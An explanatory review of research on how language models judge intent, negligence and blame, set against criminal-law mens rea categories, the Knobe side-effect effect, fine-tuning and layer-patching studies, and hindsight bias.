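# How language models attribute intent and blame when assisting legal, workplace and moderation decisions

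## What do courts, employers and platforms need to know about a person's state of mind?

Courts, employers and online platforms often have to decide what a person meant to do, what they knew and what they should have foreseen. A prosecutor who charges murder instead of manslaughter is making a claim about the defendant's mind. So is a manager who dismisses an employee for sabotage instead of retraining them, or a moderator who removes a post as abuse when its author may have been quoting abuse to complain about it. Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now assist people with all of these decisions. Research on how the models attribute intent and blame takes many of its cases and questions from criminal law and moral psychology, so it is hard to follow without some of the vocabulary of both.

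### The mental element in criminal law

Lawyers use the term *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", for the mental state that a crime requires in addition to the act. Giffin and Lombrozo, in *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*, trace the requirement to a change in the purpose of English courts. Early English law existed to compensate victims before a blood feud broke out. A man who killed his neighbour's sheep caused the same loss whether he did it deliberately or by accident, so his intent made no difference. Courts began to consider what wrongdoers had known and intended once they also began to punish them, and as the church's influence grew in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

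The standard modern vocabulary in the United States comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state legislatures that the Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, adopted in 1962. Thirty-four states had enacted new criminal codes by 1983 that drew on it to some degree, though some took much more than others. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability* reproduces its central rule almost word for word: nobody is guilty of a crime without having acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person causes a result

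- *purposely*, if causing it is his "conscious object";
- *knowingly*, if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it;
- *recklessly*, if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation;
- *negligently*, if he should be aware of such a risk, and his failure to notice it is a gross deviation from the care of a reasonable person, the imagined careful person who serves as the law's yardstick.

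Suppose a worker opens a gas valve to clear a line and goes home with the valve still open, and the gas kills a colleague in the next room. The cases in the table below differ only in the worker's state of mind. The offences come from H2O's *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, an open casebook's reprint of the homicide rules, and the prison terms are the ordinary maximums in the American Law Institute's edition.

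| What is in the worker's mind | Level | Offence | Longest ordinary prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants the colleague dead | Purpose | Murder | Life |
| He wants to wreck the machinery, and is practically certain that the gas will also kill the colleague he has seen asleep next door | Knowledge | Murder | Life |
| He smells gas and realises that someone may be next door, but he is late and leaves | Recklessness | Manslaughter | 10 years |
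| It never occurs to him to check the valve, though checking it is the most basic step of the shutdown | Negligence | Negligent homicide | 5 years |
| A faulty panel shows the valve as closed, and he has no reason to doubt it | None (pure accident) | No crime | None |

The law of homicide treats purpose and knowledge alike. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) illustrates why with an example from the Law Commission, the body that proposes law reform in England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if it explodes. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and an English jury may infer intent only if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised this.

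The distinction between knowledge and recklessness matters much more, because it usually separates murder from manslaughter. Recklessness counts as murder only when it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Ordinary people also find this distinction the hardest to draw. Giffin and Lombrozo describe a 2011 experiment by Shen and colleagues in which lay participants did only slightly better than chance at telling knowing conduct from reckless conduct.

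Recklessness and negligence can involve the same risk. They differ in whether the worker thought of the risk, which a court normally has to infer from what he did and said. A mistaken belief can also move him to a lower row of the table. If he thought someone had disconnected the line, he did not know he was endangering anyone and did not consciously take the risk, but he may still be negligent if he was grossly careless in believing it.

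Failing to close the valve is an omission, and under the code an omission by itself supports a conviction only where the law imposes a duty to act. This worker opened the valve himself, so his conduct includes an act. If a colleague had opened it, prosecutors would have to show that this worker had a legal duty to shut it. Strict liability offences require no guilty mind. Giffin and Lombrozo give the example of a driver who gets a speeding ticket even though her speedometer was broken through no fault of her own. A safety regulation could treat an open valve the same way, but the American Law Institute confines strict liability to offences punishable by nothing worse than a fine.

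### Five judgments that are easy to confuse

Asking whether the worker is "responsible" for the death could mean several different things. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychology, notes that researchers have almost entirely given up the word because of this ambiguity. At least five judgments hide behind it:

- *causation*, whether leaving the valve open brought about the death;
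- *intent*, what the worker was aiming at or knew would happen;
- *wrongness*, whether he did something wrong;
- *blame*, how much criticism he deserves;
- *punishment*, what should happen to him.

In law, causation starts from a "but for" test, which the open valve meets if the colleague would not have died without it. That test alone is too broad. If the colleague smells gas, runs outside and is killed by lightning, the open valve is still a "but for" cause of the death. The code excludes results that are too remote or accidental to bear fairly on a person's liability, such as this one, because lightning is not part of the risk that makes an open gas valve dangerous.

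The everyday meaning of "intentional" does not quite match the legal meaning of intent. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) reviews experiments on what people mean by doing something "intentionally". People look for a desire, a belief about how to satisfy it, an intention to act, an awareness of acting, and skill. In one story, a darts novice hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try and then misses badly. Most participants (77%) agreed that he had wanted to hit it, but only 16% said that he had hit it intentionally. When he hit it twice in a row, 55% said that the first hit was intentional. Criminal law does not require skill. Ashton cites the case of an assassin who shoots from so far away that he expects to miss, but who still intends the killing if the bullet lands. A study that asks whether someone acted "intentionally" may therefore not measure purpose in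 the legal sense.

The other three judgments differ most clearly in how much they depend on outcomes. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) opens with two friends, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from the same bar and lose control on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree and Peter hits a young girl. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced two and a half to fifteen years in prison for killing her. Most people feel that the two men behaved equally badly, but few would give them the same sentence.

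Cushman tested this intuition with stories that independently varied what a person wanted, what they believed and what happened. In one, Jenny is welding with a partner in a sculpture class. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or does not, she either believes the heat will travel down the metal and burn it or does not, and the partner either is burned or happens to let go in time. Eight settings with eight combinations each gave 64 stories. Separate groups of 160 online volunteers rated how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the person deserved or how much punishment they deserved, on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

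| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief mattered most for every question, which fits how the law treats knowledge. Serving a guest a cake you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you don't want to hurt anyone. But whether harm occurred mattered about seven times as much for judgments of blame and punishment as for judgments of wrongness.

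In the stories for a further experiment, the harm always happened, but sometimes it had another cause: Jenny's partner lets go in time and then picks up a different piece of hot metal. Participants gave a would-be attacker less blame and punishment in this version than when nobody was burned, although her plan was the same and had failed in the same way. Cushman explains this with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and examine the state of mind behind it. Judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the second process, while blame and punishment draw on both. When people trace a harm to another cause, they partly excuse the would-be attacker. When there is no harm, they don't look for a cause, so they judge her by her bad intention.

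*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) offers a different account, in which an observer assigns blame by asking a fixed series of questions. After noticing that something has gone wrong, the observer asks whether a person caused it and, if so, whether they did it intentionally. If the worker left the valve open on purpose, the observer asks why. He may have been venting gas to prevent a bigger explosion, and a good enough reason removes most of the blame. If he left it open by accident, the observer asks whether he should have prevented the death (was the valve his job?) and whether he could have (was there any way for him to know?). Those two questions are close to the legal idea of negligence. On this view, blame depends partly on outcomes because its purpose is to change behavior, and a community wants people to take more care as well as to mean less harm. Malle also notes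 that in ordinary language it is natural to ask how much blame someone deserves for what happened, but hardly anyone asks how wrong "what happened" was.

The two accounts differ over whether an outcome adds to blame directly or only by making the person look careless. The most recent review, by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, finds evidence for both. Observers infer more negligence when the harm is severe, but they also recommend harsher punishment than the inferred negligence can account for. Whether people judge wrongness, blame and permissibility separately is not completely settled either. Malle cites two studies in which people gave very similar ratings for all three, and he considers the effects of outcomes on moral judgment weak overall.

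### Where the outcome belongs

An outcome effect is any change in judgments of a person's mind, fault or blame that comes only from how things turned out. Whether such a change is an error depends on which judgment changed. Causation depends on the outcome, because nobody can have caused a death that didn't happen. The choice of offence depends on it too. If the room next door had been empty, the reckless worker could not have committed manslaughter. This may seem unfair to Peter, but it is a deliberate legal rule, not an error by the person applying it.

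The worker closed the door behind him before anybody died, and what he wanted, knew or ignored at that moment does not depend on who was in the next room. Giffin and Lombrozo argue that a finding of mens rea should not rest on features of the outcome that are incidental to the mental state behind it. They also observe that this is difficult for jurors, who start from the outcome and have to work backwards to the mental state. Psychologists have documented two ways this reasoning goes wrong. Hindsight bias makes an event look more foreseeable to people who know that it happened. The Knobe effect is a tendency to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is harmful but not when it is helpful, so judgments of intent vary with outcome valence (whether the result was good or bad).

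An outcome can be legitimate evidence of how easy a danger was to notice. If an investigator does not know how much gas escaped, an explosion suggests that it was a lot, and a large leak is easier to notice. An experiment that states the risk and what the person knew largely removes this reason for considering the outcome.

The result a judge or juror wants can also distort a finding of intent. Giffin and Lombrozo describe a 2012 study by Mueller, Solan and Darley about an injured worker who would receive more money only if his employer had harmed him intentionally. Participants overwhelmingly said that the employer had. When the researchers later asked them to classify the employer's state of mind, most of the same people correctly chose knowing, reckless or negligent, depending on the version they had read. They understood the categories but misapplied them so that the worker would get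 the money. A single answer about intent, from a person or a machine, may therefore not reflect what the respondent thinks about someone's state of mind.

Blame is the difficult middle case. The death should not affect blame if blame is only a judgment about the worker's state of mind, but some effect is defensible if blame is also a way of making people more careful. Empirical work cannot settle which view is right. So a respondent who blames the worker more because somebody died has not necessarily made a mistake, but it is a mistake to conclude from the death alone that he must have known about the gas.

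### The same distinctions at work and online

Employers seldom use the legal terms, but they similarly sort conduct into deliberate misconduct, carelessness and honest error. Acas, the British public body for workplace relations, sets out the basic disciplinary procedure in its *Code of Practice on Disciplinary and Grievance Procedures* (2015). Gross misconduct, the most serious category, can justify dismissal without notice for a first offence. Acas's examples include theft, fraud, physical violence and gross negligence, so an employee can be dismissed for extreme carelessness as well as for dishonesty. Less serious poor performance usually leads to a warning that states the improvement required.

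The Acas definition of gross misconduct covers acts that are serious in themselves and acts with serious consequences. Two workers who are equally careless with the same valve can therefore end up in different categories because only one of them had a colleague nearby who was hurt. An employer who follows the code needs to judge how careless the worker was separately from how bad the result was, even though both may count towards the decision to dismiss.

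Platform rules often depend on the purpose of a post. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, lets users repeat a slur or someone else's hateful remark to condemn it or report on it, and lets people use a slur about themselves, as long as the intention is clear. If it is unclear, a moderator, or a model doing the moderator's job, may remove the post. In a criminal trial, by contrast, the prosecution has to prove every element of an offence, including the mental one, beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror who has a reasonable doubt about intent has to acquit.

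### How researchers measure these judgments

Most of the research uses vignettes, short written cases in which the experimenter changes one detail and holds the rest fixed. The story of Jenny's welding is one, and any two rows of the valve table would make another. If ratings differ between the two versions, the changed detail caused the difference. Vignettes are artificial, however, because they can state as fact what Jenny believes, which no real case file does.

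In a between-subjects design each respondent sees one version of a case, and in a within-subjects design each respondent sees all of them. Somebody who reads both endings of the valve story will probably notice that only the ending differs, and may adjust the second answer to stay consistent with the first. Respondents in a between-subjects design can't make that comparison, which also puts them closer to the position of a juror, who hears only about what did happen. Cushman combined the two designs by, first, having different groups answer the wrongness and blame questions and, second, giving each participant eight stories that covered all eight combinations, each in a different setting. A between-subjects test of a language model uses a new conversation for each vignette, so that earlier vignettes are not in the model's input.

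Some studies also compare two stages of the same model. A base model has only learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of writing. A fine-tuned model, such as the chatbots the public uses, has been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. If a pattern of blame appears only after fine-tuning, the further training is the likely source. If the base model already has it, the pattern probably comes from the writing the model learned from.

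The last tool is the effect size *d*, which researchers use to compare results across studies. It is the difference between two average answers, divided by the spread of the answers (their standard deviation):

$$d = \frac{\text{average}_1 - \text{average}_2}{\text{spread}}$$

Suppose people rate the worker's blame, on average, at 5 out of 7 when the colleague dies and at 4 when nobody is hurt. If their answers have a spread of 1.62, *d* is 1 / 1.62, or about 0.6. If a model gives the same two averages with a spread of only 0.88, *d* is 1 / 0.88, or about 1.1. By the usual rule of thumb in psychology, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so the model appears to have a large outcome effect and the people a medium one, although the death raised the average rating by one point in both cases.

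This is a serious problem for comparisons between models and people, because the spread means something different in each case. Among people it reflects real disagreement, because some are strict, some are lenient, and some read the story carelessly. A hundred answers from one model all come from a single system and tend to be much more alike. The researcher can even change the spread by adjusting the model's randomness setting. With randomness turned off, every answer to a given vignette may be identical, making the spread zero and *d* meaningless. A large *d* for a model may therefore mean that the outcome changed its judgment a lot, or only that it gives nearly the same answer every time. The researcher can distinguish the two by looking at the raw gap in scale points alongside the spread.

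## Does a harmful side effect make a model see more intent?

The best-known test of whether an outcome changes judgments of intent is a story about a company chairman, from the philosopher Joshua Knobe's 2003 paper *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment suffers. A second version replaces "harm" with "help", and the environment benefits.

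Knobe gave one version or the other to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Among those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Among those who read about help, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally, even though his knowledge and indifference were the same in both versions. Knobe repeated the test on 42 people with a story about a lieutenant and his soldiers, and the figures were 77% for harm and 30% for help.

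These samples were small, and the effect may be larger in the general population. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put a German version of the chairman case to 2,295 randomly selected people in Germany. Of those asked about the harm, 90.5% called it intentional, compared with 7.5% of those asked about the help. That is a gap of 83 percentage points, compared with 59 in Knobe's sample. After adjustment for other characteristics, the gap was about 11 points wider among people in managerial jobs, and about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans. The answers of a model that says "yes" to every harm and "no" to every help are therefore closer to ordinary people's than Knobe's original figures suggest.

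### Models on the chairman case

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran the chairman case 1,040 times on GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), an OpenAI model from late 2022, split evenly between the harm and help versions. They report answers about blame and praise, which are not direct evidence about intent. In every run of the harm version, the model gave the chairman the maximum blame, seven on a seven-point scale, compared with 49% of the people in a large earlier replication. But in 99.2% of runs of the help version, it also gave him the maximum praise, which hardly any of those people did.

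The researchers then reversed the order of the answer options. The model still gave maximum blame in 94% of the harm runs, but it gave no praise in 96.3% of the help runs. In both orders, it nearly always picked whichever amount of praise was listed last. The order of the options therefore determined whether GPT-3.5 appeared to treat harm and help alike, as in the first version, or with extreme asymmetry, as in the second.

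In the first of eight experiments in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots whether the chairman had acted intentionally. They collected 100 answers each from OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 answered that he had in every harm case and in no help case. GPT-4's answers were this uniform even though the researchers had set its randomness above the default to get more variety. Llama 2 showed a weaker version of the same asymmetry.

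Models that gave very different answers about intent in the two versions did not always give very different ratings of blame and praise. Claude 2.1's ratings differed less between the versions than the other models' did, and it gave the helpful chairman exactly 3 out of 6 for praise every time. Yet its answers about intent differed between the versions as completely as GPT-4's.

The effect sizes for blame and praise ranged from 1.58 to 11.06, but the largest is so high largely because the models' answers varied so little. In the harm version, the models' blame ratings had an average spread of 0.30 points, compared with 1.32 among people.

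The order of the questions may have contributed to the split on intent. Each model, like the human participants, rated blame or praise first and then answered about intent. Language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so a model that has just assigned heavy blame may be more likely to say the act was intentional. Park and colleagues saw this tendency in GPT-3.5 in a different survey, where its moral ratings shifted towards whichever political label it had just given itself. Neither study tested the effect of question order by asking about intent alone.

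Newer models show the effect too. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, rebuilt twelve classic experiments, including both of Knobe's, and ran them on ten models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. None of these is a leading model of late 2026. For each experiment the researchers compute the probability that the human data and the model's data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists:

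$$A = \pi_h \pi_a + (1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a)$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the probability that the effect is real given the human answers, and $\pi_a$ is the same probability given the model's answers. The score is high if both sets of answers show the effect or if neither does. Four of the models averaged 0.968 on Knobe's experiments. The average for single models across all twelve experiments was 0.397, so the Knobe effect is unusually easy to reproduce.

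However, the score does not measure the size of the effect. The human evidence for the Knobe effect is so strong that $\pi_h$ is close to 1, which makes the score almost equal to $\pi_a$. A model that splits 82% to 23%, as people in the park did, would score close to 1, and so would a model that splits 100% to 0%. The result shows that models from 2025 and 2026 still have the asymmetry, but not whether they exaggerate it as GPT-4 did.

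### Does fine-tuning create the effect?

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for the origin of the effect by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions. They used Meta's Llama, Mistral AI's Mistral and Google's Gemma, three model families whose internal workings researchers can examine.

The researchers took 80 scenarios from *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, a 2015 study of the effect in people by Ngo and colleagues. Half have a harmful side effect and half a helpful one. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to make a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies and does not care at all. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the babies' death. Each model answered the whole set 283 times, to match the number of people in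 the earlier research, and the researchers varied the randomness setting slightly between runs.

Their measure of the Knobe effect is the mean rating for harmful side effects minus the mean rating for helpful ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{Knobe}} = \mu_{\text{neg}} - \mu_{\text{pos}}$$

A value of 0 means that it made no difference whether the side effect was harmful or helpful, and 10 is the largest possible value. The human figures in the last row come from an earlier study by Zucchelli and colleagues. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training sets.

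| Respondent | Gap in base model | Harm, after fine-tuning | Help, after fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
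| People | n/a | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The gap grew in every model after fine-tuning, which is the study's best-supported finding. Raimondi and colleagues also conclude that language models often amplify the human bias, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only the two larger Gemma models exceed the human figure. The smallest Gemma falls just short of it, and the Llama and Mistral models show about half of it. The human figure comes from 22 people who rated 20 of the 80 scenarios, and the researchers describe it as only a qualitative reference point. They also suggest that the effect grows with model size, which is true for Gemma, but the 8B Llama has a slightly smaller gap than the 1B one.

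Mistral and the mid-sized Llama show small gaps between their ratings of harmful and helpful side effects because they rate foreseen side effects as fairly intentional in general, including the helpful ones. The Llama rates harmful side effects only half a point higher than people do but helpful ones two points higher, and Mistral is similar. Their small gaps therefore do not mean that they judge intent more carefully than people. The 27B Gemma is the only model in the table whose rating for helpful side effects fell during fine-tuning, from 4.44 to 3.76, and it comes closest to the all-or-none answers of GPT-4.

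The base models show almost no gap between harm and help. Raimondi and colleagues argue that the asymmetry is latent in the human writing that base models learn from, and that fine-tuning brings it out by rewarding consistent answers that people like. That is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation. Without training in following instructions, a base model may respond to a request for a rating with a number that has little to do with the story. Such numbers would average near the middle of the scale for both harm and help, and the base models' averages do lie between 3.5 and 5.6. The paper doesn't report testing the base models on plainly deliberate acts and plain accidents. If they rated these differently, their similar ratings for harm and help in cases like Bill's would be informative.

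Even if fine-tuning is the source, the study does not show which part of it is responsible. Developers typically fine-tune a model first on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers, and the researchers leave separating the effects of these two stages to future work.

### Removing the effect by layer patching

The researchers then tried to find where in the model the effect arises and remove it. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 in the experiment's Llama and Mistral models and 42 in its 9B Gemma. Each layer receives a long list of numbers for every piece of the text, adds to it and passes the result to the next layer. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. The final layer's numbers determine the next word, or in this case the rating.

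The researchers first compared these numbers for harmful and helpful scenarios. The numbers differed most in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned models and hardly differed in any layer of the base models. By itself, this difference is weak evidence of bias, because a model that understands the stories should represent one in which babies die differently from one in which they are saved, even if it judges intent identically in both.

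The more direct test is layer patching, which works because a base model and its fine-tuned version have the same structure:

1. Run a scenario through the base model and save the residual stream after a chosen layer, for example layer 15.
2. Insert those numbers into the fine-tuned model at the same point, in place of its own.
3. Let the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model finish the computation, and record the rating.
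4. Do this for all 80 scenarios and calculate the gap between harm and help.
5. Repeat the procedure for every other layer.

At the layer where patching worked best, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a specific set of layers and that replacing the activity of one critical layer is enough to eliminate it.

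The procedure does not show that the effect belongs to one layer. The numbers after layer 15 contain the work of layers 1 to 15, so replacing them with the base model's numbers discards everything the fine-tuned model did in those layers. Patching after the last layer would leave almost nothing of the fine-tuned model, so the gap would have to be close to the base model's, which was at most 0.51. Some layer was therefore almost certain to give a large reduction. To isolate one layer's effect, the researchers would need to replace only that layer's contribution and keep the fine-tuned model's work in the layers below it.

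They also chose the best layer using the same 80 scenarios on which they report its success. Because they tried 32 or 42 layers and published the lowest gap, some of the improvement may be luck, and testing the chosen layer on new scenarios would show how much. The paper also reports only the gap after patching, without the ratings behind it. A hybrid that answered 5 to every question would have a gap of zero but be useless for judging intent.

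To check whether patching damages the model in other ways, the researchers ran four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, using a central layer with a low gap in each model. They report "only minor regressions around 1%". That is roughly true of the averages, but individual test scores changed more, in both directions. The table shows the two tests whose scores changed most, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

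| Model and test | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 42.6% | 55.9% | 46.1% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 59.5% | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.1% | 54.1% | 53.4% |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 45.4% | 60.2% | 55.4% |
| Gemma, MMLU | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.7% |

After patching, Mistral lost almost ten points on TruthfulQA and gained six on MMLU, so its average barely changed. Both scores moved most of the way back to the base model's, as we would expect if patching mostly undoes fine-tuning and removes the Knobe effect along with much else. Llama and Gemma kept more of their TruthfulQA gains, so the damage varied between models. Still, a tool that makes a model less truthful is a poor choice for a court or an employer. Anyone using it would also need the matching base model, which the developers of most commercial chatbots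 do not release.

### Do models simply remember the story?

The chairman case is so famous that it probably appears many times in a model's training data, along with the percentages. A model's answer might therefore repeat the literature and reveal little about how it would judge an unfamiliar person. Text a model consults can also give the answer directly. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) describes a way of condensing many worked examples into a page of rules for a model to consult. The page for questions about causes and intentions mentions the Knobe effect by name. It prescribes "yes" for a harmful side effect that someone foresaw and "no" for a helpful one, with a CEO and the environment as its example. The same page also prescribes "no" for a hunter who knows that his shot will scare an eagle, which seems inconsistent because scaring the eagle doesn't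 help it.

Liu and colleagues tested for memorisation by rewording Knobe's stories without changing the facts and, separately, by replacing named people, places and institutions with generic descriptions. The agreement score fell only slightly, from 0.968 to 0.924 with the rewording and 0.916 with the generic descriptions. The researchers also asked models to identify the source of the experiment. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in every run and GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in only 5% of runs, but both reproduced the effect almost perfectly. In an economic game about trust, DeepSeek named the source in 95% of runs and GPT-OSS-120b in 65%, but neither behaved like the original participants.

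These tests make it unlikely that models reproduce the effect only when they recognise Knobe's exact words. They are less informative about whether models learned the usual answer from similar stories. The rewritten stories still have an indifferent decision-maker, a warning and a side effect, and psychologists have published many variations on that plot. A model could have learned the answer from those variations without being able to name Knobe.

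*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, matched people's ratings on 30 published moral scenarios but often missed small rewordings that changed the meaning. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. A model that matches human judgment on a familiar case may therefore diverge from it on a real case that looks similar but differs in one decisive fact.

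Newly written cases are a better test of how a model judges intent when it has no known answer to draw on. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated intent in ten generated dilemmas. Like people, GPT-4 gave higher ratings when the harm was a means to a goal rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. So GPT-4 responded to the structure of unfamiliar cases, at least in this small set. But its ratings correlated only weakly with Claude 2.1's (r = 0.30), although the two models had given identical answers to the chairman case. That famous vignette seems to make models look more alike than they are. The dilemmas compare harms only with other harms, so they cannot show whether the Knobe effect extends to new cases.

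### Is the effect a mistake?

Calling the Knobe effect a bias assumes that people get something wrong, and philosophers have argued for two decades about whether they do. On one side, Almeida and colleagues cite Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, who found the effect among professional judges as well. They hold that "intentional" is a non-moral concept, and that a bad outcome interferes with people's ability to apply it. On this view, intent is a fact about the chairman's mind, and his mind is the same in both versions, so at least one of the two common answers must be wrong. *The Dual Process model*, a 2025 study of how people make these judgments under mental strain, places the mistake in the harm version, where it calls the "yes" illogical because the chairman never intended the damage.

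Knobe thinks that people are using the concept correctly, and that moral considerations are part of how it works. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the psychology, presents some evidence for this. People are also more likely to say that the harmful chairman *knew* about the outcome, *decided* to bring it about and was *in favour* of it. If morality affects so many judgments about the mind, it is harder to dismiss its influence on "intentionally" as a mistake about one word. But we would see the same pattern if a desire to condemn the chairman distorted everything people thought about him.

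Attempts to reduce the effect are more informative, because a performance error, such as a careless slip, should shrink when people think harder. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) tests this with the parallel asymmetry in judgments of knowledge. Across the experiments, participants saw the harm and help cases side by side, took a test of reflective thinking and read explanations of the asymmetries. The paper presents the results as a challenge to the view that people are making a performance error.

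Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* attributes the "yes" for harm to emotion and the "no" for help to a sense of what people normally do. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* disputes that moral considerations influence these judgments through emotion. Others think that readers infer different attitudes in the two chairmen, which would mean the story does not hold the chairman's state of mind fixed. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that one explanation could fit everybody, since the effect varies in strength between social groups and some people do not show it.

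Results from models cannot settle this dispute, because a system trained on human language and preferences could pick up the pattern whether it began as a mistake or as a rule of usage. But the dispute affects what counts as improving a model. If Knobe is right, patching a model until it answers both versions identically makes it worse at understanding what English speakers mean by "intentionally", whereas if Kneer is right, the patch removes a human error.

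### What a statute would require

Statutes often avoid the ordinary language of intent or define it in their own way. Direct intent is the legal definition closest to what people ordinarily mean by an aim, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test for it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to collect it. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not directly intend that loss. Similarly, the chairman would go ahead with his program even if the environment were going to be harmed or helped anyway, so he directly intends neither outcome. Indirect intent, known as oblique intent in English law, would also cover the destruction of the car if Bob was almost certain that the fire would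 destroy it.

Direct and indirect intent correspond roughly to purpose and knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*. The answers below assume that the chairman believes what the vice-president tells him.

| What the question means | Harm version | Help version |
|---|---|---|
| Was it his purpose (direct intent)? | No | No |
| Did he know it would happen (indirect intent)? | Yes | Yes |
| Most people's use of "intentionally" | Yes | No |

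Neither legal definition produces the common human pattern or GPT-4's. If the law requires purpose, it is wrong to answer "yes" to the harm, and if knowledge is enough, it is wrong to answer "no" to the help. A model applying a defined term should give the same answer to both versions, whether Knobe or Kneer is right about ordinary language.

The philosophical dispute matters in law when a statute uses "intentionally" without defining it and a court relies on the word's ordinary meaning. On Knobe's account, a model that labels the harm intentional applies that meaning correctly. On Kneer's, the model repeats a common error, and a court that adopted its answer would be treating the badness of the result as evidence about the defendant's mind. The *Model Penal Code* avoids this problem by defining "intentionally" as "purposely". A model that applied the everyday meaning in a case under the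 code would therefore find purpose when the defendant had acted only knowingly.

Mistaking knowledge for purpose might change nothing in a homicide case, where the code treats the two alike, but it would be serious for an offence that requires purpose. People also credit the harmful chairman with more knowledge, and if models do the same, they could mistake a reckless killing for murder. The model studies of the chairman case and of Bill's gadget don't show whether models make either error, because they tested only how models apply the word "intentionally" or assign blame. None included the statutory definitions with separate questions about whether the person wanted the result and whether he knew it would follow.

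## Does knowing that harm happened make a model find more negligence?

Unlike the chairman in Knobe's story, who knew what his program would do, the person in a negligence case usually did not expect the harm, and a court has to decide whether they should have. Almeida and colleagues introduce the problem with two equally drunk drivers, much like Cushman's. John hits and severely injures a pedestrian, while Paul drives home without incident. People often judge John more harshly. Philosophers call it moral luck when how much blame a person gets depends on something they did not control.

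### Two routes from an accident to blame

Hindsight can lead an observer to blame John more in a series of steps:

1. The observer learns that John hit a pedestrian.
2. The accident now seems to have been likely from the start.
3. If it was likely, John had no good reason to believe that he would get home safely.
4. Overlooking a likely danger is more careless than overlooking a remote one, so John seems more negligent.
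5. Someone who was more negligent deserves more blame and punishment.

Hindsight bias enters at step 2, and the later steps follow fairly reasonably from it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described the bias in 1975. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of how people adjust their trust in automated systems, gives two other names for it, "creeping determinism" and the "knew-it-all-along effect".

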